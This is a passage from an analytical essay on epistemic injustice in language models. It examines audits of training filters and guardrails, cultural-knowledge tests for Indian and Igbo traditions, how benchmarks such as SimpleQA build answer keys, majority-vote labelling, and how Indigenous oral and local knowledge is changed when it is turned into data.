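| Object of analysis: where to look | The summary |
| Base knowledge: what the output should reflect | The facts in the original article |
| Alternative: a better output | "Police officers shot and killed him" |
| De-emphasis: how the two differ | The wording hides who fired |
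| Background conditions: the unjust pattern that the output continues | News media often play down police violence |

The last item matters most, because every summary leaves something out. Liu and colleagues also tested an article about thieves in Edinburgh who posed as police officers and robbed tourists. The article mentioned Chilean and Chinese victims, and suspects who looked southern European, but the summary omitted all the nationalities. The researchers could not identify any injustice that this omission would continue, so they did not call it erasure.

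The scheme also handles secret songs sensibly. If nobody should expect a model to include them, they are not part of the base knowledge, so leaving them out does not erase anything.

Applying the scheme to Mollema's example shows that the example lacks an alternative. Mollema says that a model need not answer along Akan lines by default, but does not say how it should answer. Mentioning *okra* to everyone who asks about the body would be absurd, since thousands of other peoples could demand the same for their own concepts. It would be more reasonable for a model to use Akan concepts when someone writes in Twi (an Akan language) or asks about an Akan funeral. Researchers could give a model 100 such questions and have Akan speakers judge the answers.

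Mollema also describes a clearer case of erasure than the Akan one, though it has little to do with Western data. Reporters asked the Chinese model DeepSeek who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei was, and it replied that it could not answer. It could have given a short biography instead, and it refused against a background of the Chinese state censoring its critics.

Liu and colleagues do not claim that their scheme removes moral disagreement. People who dispute the background conditions will still dispute the verdict, but they will at least know what they disagree about.

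### An audit of filters and guardrails

Developers can remove a group from a model's output with pretraining filters or, later, with guardrails. Guardrails are separate models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers during use and block those they classify as unsafe. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined both filters and guardrails.

They took English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and picked out those that mentioned a gender, a nationality or a person whose gender and birthplace they could look up. They ran four filters on these sentences: a list of slurs, a list of sexual words that Google used for its C4 collection, and two classifiers trained to detect toxic or abusive language. They also entered the sentences as user messages into three guardrails: Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the research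 model MD-Judge.

The table gives the percentage of sentences that some of these systems flagged, for four of the ten regions with enough sentences to compare.

| Region mentioned | Sexual-word list | Dolma toxicity classifier | Llama-Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central America | 99.3 | 8.1 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |
| Eastern Asia | 82.2 | 31.0 | 51.8 | 59.9 | 82.7 |
| Northern America | 64.7 | 22.4 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 61.5 |
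| Western Europe | 46.4 | 29.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |

Llama-Guard's baseline flagging rate, for all regions other than Central America, was 26.2 per cent. The audit also found differences by gender. Llama-Guard flagged 30.1 per cent of sentences mentioning women and 19.4 per cent of those mentioning men. The rate was 38.1 per cent for transgender people and 21.5 per cent for cisgender people. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that developers erase marginalised groups from the training data and then from the output.

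The Central American figure is much less alarming than it looks, because Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates on 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, not on ordinary web text. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 sentences mention Hondurans and 10,000 mention Belgians, and the filters flag 100 of those about Hondurans and 2,000 of those about Belgians. If a guardrail then flags 96 of the 100 and 130 of the 2,000, its rates are 96 per cent for Hondurans and 6.5 per cent for Belgians, although it has flagged more sentences about Belgians. On the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail classified only between 1.5 and 4.2 per cent as unsafe.

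The published rates don't quite fit the description of the sample, either. If every sentence had triggered at least one of the four filters, the four rates for any region would add up to at least 100 per cent. For Western Europe they add up to 90.5 per cent, so the sample must have included some unflagged sentences.

The sexual-word list caught almost all of the Central American sentences, while the slur list caught 0.2 per cent and the toxicity classifier 8.1 per cent. The audit used United Nations regions, which count Mexico as part of Central America. One likely explanation is a cluster of pornography listings or adult advertisements that use nationalities as categories. The audit's own examples from the crawl include advertisements for webcam shows and call girls. If this explanation is right, deleting the sentences would remove a demeaning picture of Central Americans and very little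 of what they know. But lists of this kind ignore context, and earlier research found that they also delete harmless text by sex educators and gay writers. Reading a hundred of the sentences could settle whether the explanation is right.

In another part of the audit, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 per cent of what the guardrails flagged. Some of the mistakes are easy to recognise. The Dolma classifier flagged a sentence about scraping a little skin off a wart to examine it. One student would have kept it because people with warts need the information. The automated systems also flagged a review that described a drag queen character as a stand-in for the activist Sylvia Rivera.

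Sentences about sex workers were harder to judge. The students marked 41 for removal because they treated sex workers as goods, and 22 rather similar ones for keeping because sex workers would otherwise disappear from the data. The two students agreed with each other on 85 per cent of all decisions, with a moderate kappa of 0.46, but they cannot speak for the groups the sentences mention. The sample also deliberately included extra sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so 88.5 per cent is not the filters' error rate on the web as a whole.

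The audit is good evidence that a crude word list still influences what counts as harmful, and that guardrails often classify text the same way. It is weak evidence that these systems erase Central Americans' knowledge, because it counted sentences *about* people, whoever wrote them, and did not compare a model trained on filtered text with one trained on unfiltered text to see what knowledge the first lacked.

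### Indian epics and Igbo customs

Knowledge that passes the filters may still not reach the user. Rathore tested this on three Indian traditions: the epic of Pabuji, which priest-singers in Rajasthan perform in front of a painted scroll; Tamil Sangam poetry, about 2,000 years old; and Bengali folk tales from an 1883 collection. The models Claude Sonnet and Gemini wrote 54 short pieces from prompts in English or an Indian language. A program then turned each piece into a list of numbers and compared it with 10 to 21 passages from the tradition it was supposed to follow. The measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

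With prompts in an Indian language, similarity fell from 0.730 to 0.468 for the Rajasthani epic, from 0.616 to 0.504 for the Tamil poems and from 0.665 to 0.393 for the Bengali tales. Rathore describes the Bengali drop, the largest, as 27 percentage points of fidelity.

These numbers don't show that the stories were worse. The reference passages were English translations, and the comparison program had learned mainly from English, so it might give a low score to a perfect Bengali tale in Bengali, a problem Rathore acknowledges. Each Indian-language figure also rests on only six pieces, without a significance test, and the "regional language" for the Rajasthani epic was Hindi. Both models' pieces were, on average, closer to the right tradition than to the other two, which is a more secure finding, though some of that closeness may come from repeating names such as Pabuji.

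Rathore also cites a much larger study, TALES, by Bhagat and colleagues, in which 108 native speakers from 71 Indian regions judged 540 stories written by language models. They found at least one cultural misrepresentation in 88 per cent of the stories. Yet when asked directly about the same customs, the models answered correctly about 77 per cent of the time in English and 60 per cent in Indian languages. This supports part of Mollema's argument, since the models often had the knowledge but failed to use it.

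In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap for Igbo, a language with about 30 million speakers in southern Nigeria. They worked with native speakers to write 296 questions, such as how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. They gave each question to eight models, once with four possible answers and once without. A native-speaking linguist then marked 1,415 of the open answers, which covered 59 of the questions in English, in Igbo and in a mixture of the two.

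On those 59 questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0 per cent of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 97.2 and 26.0 per cent, and no other model explained more than 4.5 per cent correctly. Part of the gap probably comes from wrong options that were too easy to reject. In one, a proverb about sharing within the family was interpreted as a call for "absolute egalitarianism". Only one marker scored the open answers, and always gave the same score for accuracy and richness, so the study has in effect one measure of cultural knowledge instead of two. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are several generations old, and newer models may do much better.

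The Igbo study is more informative than Rathore's about the choice of language, because a person read the answers. For six of the eight models, switching from English to mixed English and Igbo prompts did not significantly change the accuracy of their cultural knowledge, which was already poor in English. Gemini improved from an average of 0.24 out of 2 in English to 0.78 in Igbo. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, got worse and often produced repetitive or broken text. So people do not always get a less faithful answer when they ask in their own language.

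In English, 93 per cent of the open answers were mostly invented. A made-up meaning for the kola nut does more damage than an admission of ignorance, because a young Igbo speaker in London may learn the false meaning and pass it on. Automatic checks would not reliably catch such inventions. When Uzor and colleagues had Gemini mark the other models' answers, its marks closely matched the linguist's on the quality of the Igbo, but hardly at all on whether the customs were real.

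## Whose answers count as correct in benchmarks and labels

Uzor and colleagues needed a right answer about the kola nut before they could mark a model wrong, so they worked one out with native Igbo speakers. Every benchmark and every labelled training set needs an answer key of this kind, called ground truth. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Consensus Trap* that people make a ground truth through a series of choices instead of discovering it. Someone has to choose which questions to allow, what counts as proof of an answer, and who judges.

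### Three choices behind an answer key

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) records these choices for SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time. The paid workers who wrote the questions couldn't ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right, so they had to ask for the city. Each question was also tested on four OpenAI models and dropped if all four answered correctly.

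The writer of each question supplied a link to a web page that supported the answer. A second worker then answered the question independently, and OpenAI kept it only if the two answers matched and their sources included at least two different websites. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the questions. The answer the two workers agreed on became the key, and ChatGPT marks other models' answers against it. After a third worker tried 1,000 of the questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3 per cent were faulty. One faulty question asked when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, a date on which two reputable websites disagree.

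In FACTS Parametric, part of a Google benchmark that *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes, Wikipedia must support every answer. This is sensible because the test measures how well a model recalls things it probably saw in training. But it also means a model can't lose marks for failing to recall something that Wikipedia leaves out.

Scoring rules can also reject right answers. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, rewrote correct answers to DROP, a reading test, using another spelling or date format. The official exact-match score, which requires the same characters as the answer key, fell from 100 to 33.3 per cent. They tested so few answers that the true drop could be anywhere from 36 to 92 points, but even 36 points is a large drop for a change in spelling or date format. They also read the documentation of 16 benchmarks and datasets, which always explained where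 the content came from but never specified whose needs the scores were supposed to represent.

### The founding of Sonsón

One SimpleQA question asks for the founding year of Sonsón, a municipality in the Colombian department of Antioquia. The audit *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung, September 2026) uses it to show how the benchmark's rules affect which history counts as correct. Sonsón dates its foundation to 1800, when Spain still ruled the region. The year appears in a written record and on websites, and a program can check it. A model might reply that people lived there long before the municipality existed. Under SimpleQA's grading rules, that reply would be marked "not attempted", just as "I don't know" would be, so only the history in the colonial record can earn a point.

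Few questions about earlier times would meet the rules. The Muisca, who lived in a different part of Colombia, the north-eastern Andes, counted moons. According to *The Muisca Calendar* (2008), a seventeenth-century chronicler used their count to date one ruler's reign from 1470 and the next from 1494. Either year would be a valid answer, but it would be a colonial author's conversion into Christian dates. Another chronicler placed a great ceremonial race in 1538, which doesn't fit the other accounts, so a question about the race would break the rules, as the one about Nixon does. The rules exclude anything the sources disagree on, whoever it concerns, but they probably exclude more for a people whose early history survives mainly in a few outsiders' books.

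SimpleQA has 128 questions on Colombia, and 117 of them ask when a municipality was founded. Those 117 make up one in every 37 questions in the benchmark. Zahra and colleagues say they traced all of them to one contributor. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), whose earlier paper *SimpleQA Verified* put the count at 119, also suspected a single writer, but they note that OpenAI never released the writers' identities. The attribution is therefore an inference, though a likely one. Haas and colleagues blame the incentives, because a worker who has to stump four models may well reuse a formula that does it.

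Simply counting questions by country would include these questions as coverage of the Global South. Without the Colombian ones, Zahra and colleagues found only 234 questions about the region, or 5.4 per cent of the benchmark.

Describing the whole cluster as Spanish colonial records goes too far. Haas and colleagues list the answers as 1840 for Turbo and 1968 for Tipacoque, both after Colombian independence. In those cases, only the history in the Colombian state's own records counts as correct.

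Haas and colleagues at Google cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions and kept one of the 119, which is about Tipacoque. They removed 809 questions because they relied on websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. Their version is less repetitive and has fewer wrong answers, but it still accepts only one answer per question, which must be supported by a web page.

### Checking the audit

Zahra and colleagues also scored every SimpleQA question from 0 to 2 on each of six dimensions: whether it assumes a Western setting, depends on English-language written sources, requires a single answer, credits individuals rather than groups, ignores the Global South or views it from a colonial perspective, and excludes oral knowledge. SimpleQA averaged 1.78 out of 12, where higher is worse, and a comparison set of 50 questions averaged 0.64, which they present as a large difference.

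Dependence on English sources accounts for 1.00 of the 1.14-point gap between SimpleQA and the comparison set, because every SimpleQA question scored 1 on that dimension and every comparison question scored 0. On the other five dimensions together, SimpleQA scored 0.78 and the comparison set 0.64. Even this remaining gap means little, because Zahra and colleagues wrote the 50 comparison questions themselves to show that their scheme could identify good questions. Their abstract says that every SimpleQA question *requires* English sources, but in their scheme a score of 1 means that alternatives to English sources exist. Their own list of links includes 72 to Spanish Wikipedia pages on Colombian municipalities.

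Two people scored 52 of the questions by hand and then discussed their differences. Zahra and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and negative for agreement worse than chance. After the discussion, alpha was 0.94 for the single answer and 0.76 for oral knowledge, but −0.24 for individualism and −0.40 for the Global South. Two people who have just reconciled their scores should not disagree more than chance, so either they understood the definitions differently or the calculation is wrong. An automated program scored the full benchmark. On oral knowledge, an OpenAI model that followed the same written criteria agreed with the program on only a quarter of the 52 questions.

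The regional comparison also has errors. Zahra and colleagues report that questions about the Global South, excluding Colombia, score worse than the rest. Their three groups of 234, 2,891 and 1,201 questions total 4,326, the size of the whole benchmark, although they supposedly removed 128 questions. Two of the groups average 0.83 and 0.66, which is impossible if every question scores at least 1. The researchers may have left out the English-source dimension without mentioning it.

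Even so, the result could be circular. On the dimension for colonial views of the Global South, 7.9 per cent of questions scored a point, and 8.4 per cent of all questions concern the Global South. If these are mostly the same questions, that dimension could account for nearly the whole gap. It is also the dimension on which the two people agreed least.

The audit's sound findings are those that anyone can check by counting or reading, without the scoring scheme. Haas and colleagues had already found the Colombian cluster. Encyclopedias are the main source for 72.8 per cent of the questions, and community or social sources for fewer than one in a thousand. The audit's main claim is that SimpleQA's narrowness comes from its rules and not just from a few odd questions. The rules, which Wei and colleagues published, are better evidence for this than the scores.

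### Who votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models, has no answer key. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, so the visitor's preference decides which reply counts as better. Zahra and colleagues sampled 600 conversations from a public collection. English made up 76.3 per cent of the prompts and is the language of 25.9 per cent of the world's internet users. For Chinese, the figures were 1.8 and 19.4 per cent. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each.

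They attribute the figures for internet users to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, but their reference list includes none of its publications. A better source would be unlikely to reverse such a large imbalance. However, the language of a prompt, like the language of a web page, doesn't show who wrote it. The audit also examined prompts, not votes, so someone would have to compare votes on Hindi prompts with votes on English ones to find out whether the imbalance affects the ranking.

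### American exams in other languages

To test a model in Yoruba or Korean, developers often translate an English benchmark, usually MMLU. It consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including American history and law. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 people examine 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject. At least three people saw each question, and the researchers classed it as culturally sensitive if half or more of them thought it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect.

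Global MMLU found that 28 per cent of the questions it sampled from the MMLU benchmark required cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge. Of those that required geographic knowledge, 84.9 per cent concerned North America or Europe. Western culture received 86.5 per cent of the culture tags, African cultures 1.1 per cent and Indigenous cultures 0.7 per cent. A model that fails a Yoruba translation of a question on American law may be weak in Yoruba or in American law, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

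Most of MMLU doesn't have this problem. Only about 3 per cent of the science and mathematics questions were culturally sensitive, so a well-translated physics question is a fair test in any language. Ranking the 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on only the culturally sensitive questions changed an average of 5.7 ranks, compared with 3.4 for the culturally neutral ones.

The 28 per cent is itself the result of a vote. A question counted as neutral if only one of three people noticed an assumption that the other two took for granted.

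### Questions from local sources

Newer benchmarks start with local material. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mainly from school exams, professional certificates and driving tests in 86 countries. Some questions, such as sums, have the same answer everywhere. Others, such as questions about the voting age, have a right answer that depends on the country, and the researchers call these region-conditional. The rest are about a particular place. Among these, the researchers separate facts recorded in English reference works from facts found mostly in local sources, such as facts about folk practices and traditional instruments.

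Four commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored an average of 14.5 points lower on the locally sourced facts than on the widely recorded ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest overall, at 79.7 per cent, but another model beat it in 36 of the 91 languages, in eight of them by a statistically significant margin. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the largest shares of questions that the models, taken together, answered no better than by guessing.

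GPT-5.5 also sorted the facts, labelling each one as well or poorly covered by English sources. Its labels matched human labels 76 per cent of the time. If it tends to label a fact as poorly covered when it can't answer correctly, part of the 14.5-point gap comes from the sorting.

Naming the country easily fixes the voting-age question. But Romanou and colleagues put disputed historical events in the same category, because the accepted answer varies with the national curriculum. For those questions, the ground truth is whatever the country's examiners accept. A minority in that country may have good reason to reject that answer, since an exam board in the capital can treat the minority's history the same way SimpleQA treats Sonsón's.

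Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MSQA*, looked for facts that the English-language web lacks. Native speakers wrote 1,064 questions in 11 languages from local sources, and a check found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 that were not in English. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 68.7 out of 100, on a score that penalises both wrong answers and refusals, and GPT-5.5 was second with 55.6. A Qwen model that ranked second on SimpleQA fell to eighth. (Companies have released newer models since both studies.)

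Gemini 3.1 Pro also marked the answers, including its own. It only had to check whether each reply contained the reference answer, which left little room to favour its own replies, but a second marker would have been easy to add. More importantly for Sonsón, MSQA still requires each question to have a single, unchanging answer with a written source. The founding-date question, asked in Spanish, would also meet these requirements.

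A judge's knowledge can matter as much as its neutrality. In *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), an AI judge rated how harmful image requests were. It gave higher ratings in all six regions when it had notes on each region's coded meanings. Notes with the wrong codes worked worse than none, so the increase didn't come just from telling the judge to look harder. Many of the requests were designed to have hidden meanings, so the effect may be smaller on ordinary ones.

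*Global PIQA* (2025) tests practical common sense in over 100 language varieties. Most of its question writers were language-technology researchers who speak the language they wrote in. The organisers offered all the writers authorship, which is fairer than anonymous piecework. But a computer scientist who grew up speaking Hausa may know less about some practical matters, such as storing millet, than a farmer does.

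Averaging scores can hide what local questions reveal. *ListQA* (2026) describes a benchmark in which North American topics make up 78 per cent of the total, and warns that the weakest regions, Africa and Asia, barely affect the overall score. If 2 per cent of a benchmark's questions were about Africa, a model that raised its score on them from 40 to 80 would gain 0.8 points overall. Certain regions have no benchmark for some of the cultural categories that Al Ghussin and colleagues counted.

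### Seven raters against three

Labels for training data raise the same problem, because developers usually settle disagreements between raters by majority vote. Suppose the clinic in our invented case wants to check 100 phrases that its telephone line might use with patients. Ten speakers label each phrase "polite" or "insulting". Seven live in the market town and three in the villages. All ten agree on 80 phrases. The other 20 use an older person's first name, which the seven town speakers find polite and the three village speakers find insulting.

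The majority vote labels all 20 phrases polite. Model A classifies them as polite and Model B as insulting, and both classify the other 80 correctly. The table shows the two models' scores in per cent.

| | Majority labels | Townspeople's labels | Villagers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Model B | 80 | 80 | 100 |

Model A gets a perfect score, although it is wrong about all 20 disputed phrases for every villager on the panel. The clinic would choose it and start insulting its older callers from the villages. Averaging over the ten raters would not help, because Model A would still win by 94 to 86. Most speakers of this language live in the villages, so the panel's majority may well represent only a minority of the clinic's patients.

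Real raters seldom divide so neatly, but they do disagree about where to draw the line between labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined social-media posts that raters had labelled as hateful or merely offensive, along with the words they had highlighted to justify their choice. On disputed posts, three models chose the majority's label about 70 per cent of the time. The words highlighted by raters who disagreed had an average overlap of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the 0.57 for raters who agreed. If carelessness had caused the disputes, the overlap should have been lower among raters who disagreed. These results don't show that the disagreement was between social groups, but *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups considered some material unsafe that the majority had labelled safe.

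People also disagree when no group's values seem to be at stake. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), new raters judged whether a sentence followed from a picture, contradicted it or did neither. A majority of them confirmed 83 per cent of the original "contradiction" labels and only about 70 per cent of the other two kinds.

Agreement among labellers can also be misleading, because identical labels may reflect one client's opinion or one model's prediction. In their review of 346 papers on data labelling, Munir and colleagues describe badly paid workers who give the answer they think the client wants, because a rejected answer may cost them money. People who only have to confirm a label suggested by a model tend to accept anything plausible.

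### What it costs to keep every label

The clinic could record that 70 per cent of raters called a phrase polite and 30 per cent called it insulting, instead of giving the phrase a single label. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic text, researchers have run competitions that score models against such distributions. One measure is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. A model that predicts 100 per cent polite and 0 per cent insulting has a distance of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. A model that predicts 70 and 30 per cent has a distance of 0, the best possible score.

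Estimating a distribution of answers is expensive because it takes many raters. One rater per phrase is enough for a label, but even ten give only a rough estimate of a distribution. If the population were split 70 to 30, the share in a random panel of ten would typically be off by about 14 percentage points. To reduce that to 5 points, the clinic would need 84 raters for every phrase, chosen at random. Otherwise, the result would mostly reflect whom the clinic hired.

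Keeping every label also keeps the mistakes. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement: bad instructions or careless raters, unclear text, and differences in perspective. The same 30 per cent could come from three careless raters or three offended villagers. To tell them apart, the clinic has to record who said what, or at least where they live, which may be enough to identify someone in a small village.

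Finally, a model that reports a 70–30 split rightly leaves the clinic to decide whether to use the phrase, but somebody still has to decide what the telephone line will say. Some questions can't be answered with a distribution of opinions. If three raters in ten name the wrong dose for a medicine, the clinic should correct the label, though it can be hard to tell which disputes are about facts.

The clinic's easiest improvement is to publish separate scores for townspeople and villagers. This needs no new measure, and it would have revealed the problem with Model A immediately. The villagers' score would be uncertain with only three villagers, so the clinic should recruit more of them, and it could offset this by including fewer townspeople.

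### The case for a narrow test

Wei and colleagues say that SimpleQA measures only short questions with one verifiable answer, and that whether the results carry over to longer writing is an open question. Zahra and colleagues acknowledge this. Within those limits the test is useful, because models invent facts and a benchmark with a clear answer key shows how often. Outsiders can rerun it and catch a company that exaggerates its results. A student in Antioquia who asks when Sonsón was founded is also better off with the official date than with an invented one. The monsoon forecasters likewise had to pick one definition of the rains' arrival to tell a good model from a bad one.

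The defence depends on people reading the score narrowly, which takes more care than it seems. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1 per cent with Gemini 3 Pro. That is real progress in recalling hard, short facts from the web, but the score also depends on the instructions models receive. *SimpleQA Verified*, Epoch AI's page on its own runs of the test, explains that since August 2026 the research group has told models to guess when they are unsure. Refusals fell from an average of 15 per cent of questions to under 1 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 had previously declined to answer 82 per cent. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, wanted models to decline when they weren't confident. Epoch AI's version is better for comparing what models can recall, while the original rewards the caution that would have spared Igbo users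 a made-up custom.

Other people use benchmark scores without reading the conditions attached to them. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) describe how a benchmark becomes a standard once developers, buyers and journalists rely on it. They cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which gave a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all. Zahra and colleagues worry that schools and governments in the Global South will buy AI systems because of their SimpleQA scores, though they name no case where this has happened. The effect on developers is easier to see, because they compare filters by benchmark scores, and a filter's score doesn't fall when it removes knowledge that no benchmark tests.

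That is a reason to add other tests rather than abandon SimpleQA. A school in Antioquia that wants a chatbot for history lessons could look up the chatbot's SimpleQA score and then have local teachers write 50 questions, some about the area before 1800. The teachers could mark the replies themselves and accept more than one answer where they disagree.

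## What is lost when oral, local and restricted knowledge is turned into data

The teachers in Antioquia could mark a chatbot's history answers from a page of notes, but some knowledge is harder to write down. Suppose the farming families among our 50,000 speakers burn the grass around their villages at the start of each dry season, a small patch at a time, so that later fires have little fuel and the cattle get fresh shoots. An old woman chooses the day for each hillside. She waits until a certain tree has dropped its flowers, crushes a few stems to feel whether they are still damp near the ground, and checks the wind and the neighbours downwind. Only her family may light those hillsides. As the grass burns, they sing a song with two verses for everyone and a third that only initiated adults may hear.

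A visiting researcher could reduce all this knowledge to "Burn the grass early in the dry season." That sentence is true and easy to store, translate and teach to a language model, but it leaves out almost everything a stranger would need to know to burn the grass without setting fire to the village.

### Five features that make knowledge hard to copy

Many traditions outside mainstream science describe their knowledge as relational, meaning that it consists partly of ties between people, ancestors, land and other beings. Samoans call such ties *vā*. *Making relations*, by Lythberg, Wolfgramm and colleagues, describes a 2020 meeting in Auckland where the Samoan scholar Albert Refiti said that people would almost have to create a new *vā* with AI, which is not covered by the songs and ceremonies they use for things beyond their control.

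Ubuntu, a philosophy from sub-Saharan Africa, takes a relational view of the person, best known from the saying that a person is a person through other people. Vidanaarachchi, Perera and colleagues (2026), in *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them*, describe it as centred on collective wellbeing and suggest it as one possible foundation for AI. Such a relational ethics starts from what people owe each other. When the old woman talks about her hillside, she also speaks for her family and neighbours, so a dataset that lists her as one row with one signature misdescribes her. One danger is that people can appeal to collective wellbeing to silence a member who disagrees.

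Other knowledge is tied to a place. In *Software for Educating Aboriginal Children about Place*, Verran (2006) quotes the judge in Australia's first land-rights case, who ruled against the Aboriginal claimants but found it easier to say that the clan belonged to the land than that the land belonged to the clan. She also reports that many people insist Aboriginal knowledge is out on the land, where people live it by doing things together.

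Much of this knowledge is oral. In Canada's southwest Yukon, elders and hunters of the Kluane First Nation teach each other about wild sheep by telling stories. *Reevaluating the Co-Management Success Story* (Nadasdy, 2003) reports that some elders remembered the mountains in detail from as far back as the 1920s and had heard about earlier times from their own elders.

People may also practise their knowledge instead of stating it. In testimony on openparliament.ca, Joe Dragon told a Canadian parliamentary committee about having to prove the right credentials for a government job as a wildlife biologist. Dragon had earned cultural proof at age ten by shooting a first moose and processing the whole animal. A great-aunt marked the achievement by making a shell bag from the moose's ears.

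Communities restrict some knowledge to certain people or times. Djalkiri Keeping Place's *Djalkiri Wäŋa* is a database of photographs and records from Milingimbi, in northern Australia. Senior Yolngu people make sure every story and image in it is safe for everyone to see. Wikuki Kingi, a Māori master carver who took part in the New Zealand meetings, spoke about Pou Kāpua, a carved post more than seventy feet tall. Kingi explained that its makers cannot reveal everything at once and that technical drawings could not express it.

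### Agrawal's objection to two kinds of knowledge

A list like this can be criticised as essentialist, meaning that it treats a varied group of people as if they shared one fixed nature. Agrawal (1995), in *Dismantling the Divide Between Indigenous and Scientific Knowledge*, made a similar criticism of development experts who wanted to use Indigenous knowledge to fight poverty and thought it differed from science in subject matter, method and dependence on context.

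Agrawal disputes the experts' claim that Indigenous knowledge deals with making a living and science with abstractions. He replies that their own studies describe Indigenous ideas that go well beyond practical tips, while science now affects almost every part of daily life in the West. He also disputes their claim that the two differ in method, with science open to new ideas and Indigenous knowledge closed. He argues that philosophers from Bacon to Popper had failed to find a test that separates science from everything else, and that villagers, like scientists, range from proud defenders of old methods to admirers of new ones.

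Agrawal disputes the experts' third claim, that only Indigenous knowledge depends on its context. He points out that Western development projects had often failed because they ignored local society and politics. If so, the "technical" solutions also depended on a context, which nobody had noticed because the engineers took it for granted.

Dividing knowledge into two kinds also produces strange groupings. It puts the plant classifications of the Hanunoo, a people of the Philippines, with Azande beliefs about witchcraft in central Africa, and separates those classifications from botanical taxonomy, which they resemble. The two kinds have also been in close contact since at least the fifteenth century, so they did not develop separately.

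Clapperton (2015) warns that people who prize "authentic" Indigenous knowledge, free of any science, restrict what Indigenous people can be and weaken them politically. *Traditional Ecological Knowledge and Inuit* (1999) concludes that Inuit knowledge of the environment is not different in kind from other scientific data, and that researchers should analyse it by the same rules. But it also says that this knowledge needs closer ethical care because it is often tied to particular individuals.

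These objections defeat the division of knowledge into two kinds, but the list of features is still useful if we apply it to pieces of knowledge instead of peoples. A surgeon's skill is practised, a soft-drink recipe is restricted, and a harbour pilot's knowledge is local to one harbour. By contrast, a Kluane hunter's count of sheep can be used elsewhere as easily as any other number. Restriction is also not always admirable. Agrawal notes that the Bororo of Brazil strictly forbid women to enter the men's communal houses.

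### How a database remakes a practice

The experts proposed collecting Indigenous knowledge in national and international archives and sending it wherever it might be useful. In a 2002 article, Agrawal divided this process into three steps: particularisation, validation and generalisation.

Particularisation means separating the useful-looking part of a practice from everything around it. A rural adviser who visits our speakers would pick out the early burning and leave out the neighbours, the family's rights and the song, since none of them seems to reduce the fuel. Validation means testing that part by scientific standards. A fire ecologist might burn ten plots early and ten late, then compare the damage from later fires. The old woman's test of crushing the stems could easily fail at this stage, because a technician who has never done it will feel nothing in particular. Generalisation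 means cataloguing the part that passed so that people elsewhere can use it. A ranger two thousand kilometres away can now look up "early dry-season burning" under fire management.

The ranger may save lives with it. In 1995, Agrawal complained that storing knowledge away from the people who use it was "technically the easiest, and politically the most convenient" way to preserve it. An archive can hold the burning method while the government forbids the family to light fires. Agrawal wanted Indigenous peoples to have more autonomy so they could keep practising what they know, with or without an archive.

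### What the Yukon committee did with the elders' testimony

Nadasdy made a related argument in 1999 about wildlife management in the Yukon and developed it in later work. The main case is a committee that met from 1995 to 1998 to deal with a decline in Dall sheep, mountain sheep whose curling horns make them valuable trophies. Its members included First Nation people, government biologists, environmental groups and the outfitters who run trophy hunts. They had to consider both scientific and traditional knowledge. Nadasdy did three years of fieldwork in Burwash Landing and attended every meeting.

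To combine what they knew, the members turned it into written text, numbers and lines on maps. Nadasdy's *The Anti-politics of TEK* (traditional ecological knowledge) describes what happens to First Nation experience in such projects as compartmentalisation and distillation. Managers sort people's experience into their own categories and keep only what they can use. They leave out as irrelevant anything that might support a different way of managing wildlife.

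For example, the committee debated a rule that let hunters shoot only "full curl" rams, whose horns had grown through a complete circle. Rams usually reach this stage in their eighth or ninth year, and most die between seven and ten. Kluane members objected that old rams teach the younger ones how to mate and survive, so killing too many does damage far out of proportion to their numbers. One person compared it to killing all the elders in a village. The Kluane members wanted a quota instead.

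Biologists searched the scientific literature and found no evidence against the rule, and the committee never seriously considered recommending a quota. Yet biologists already opposed shooting ewes for a similar reason: when a ewe dies, the herd also loses her future lambs. They could estimate how many lambs would be lost, but they could not quantify what a ram teaches.

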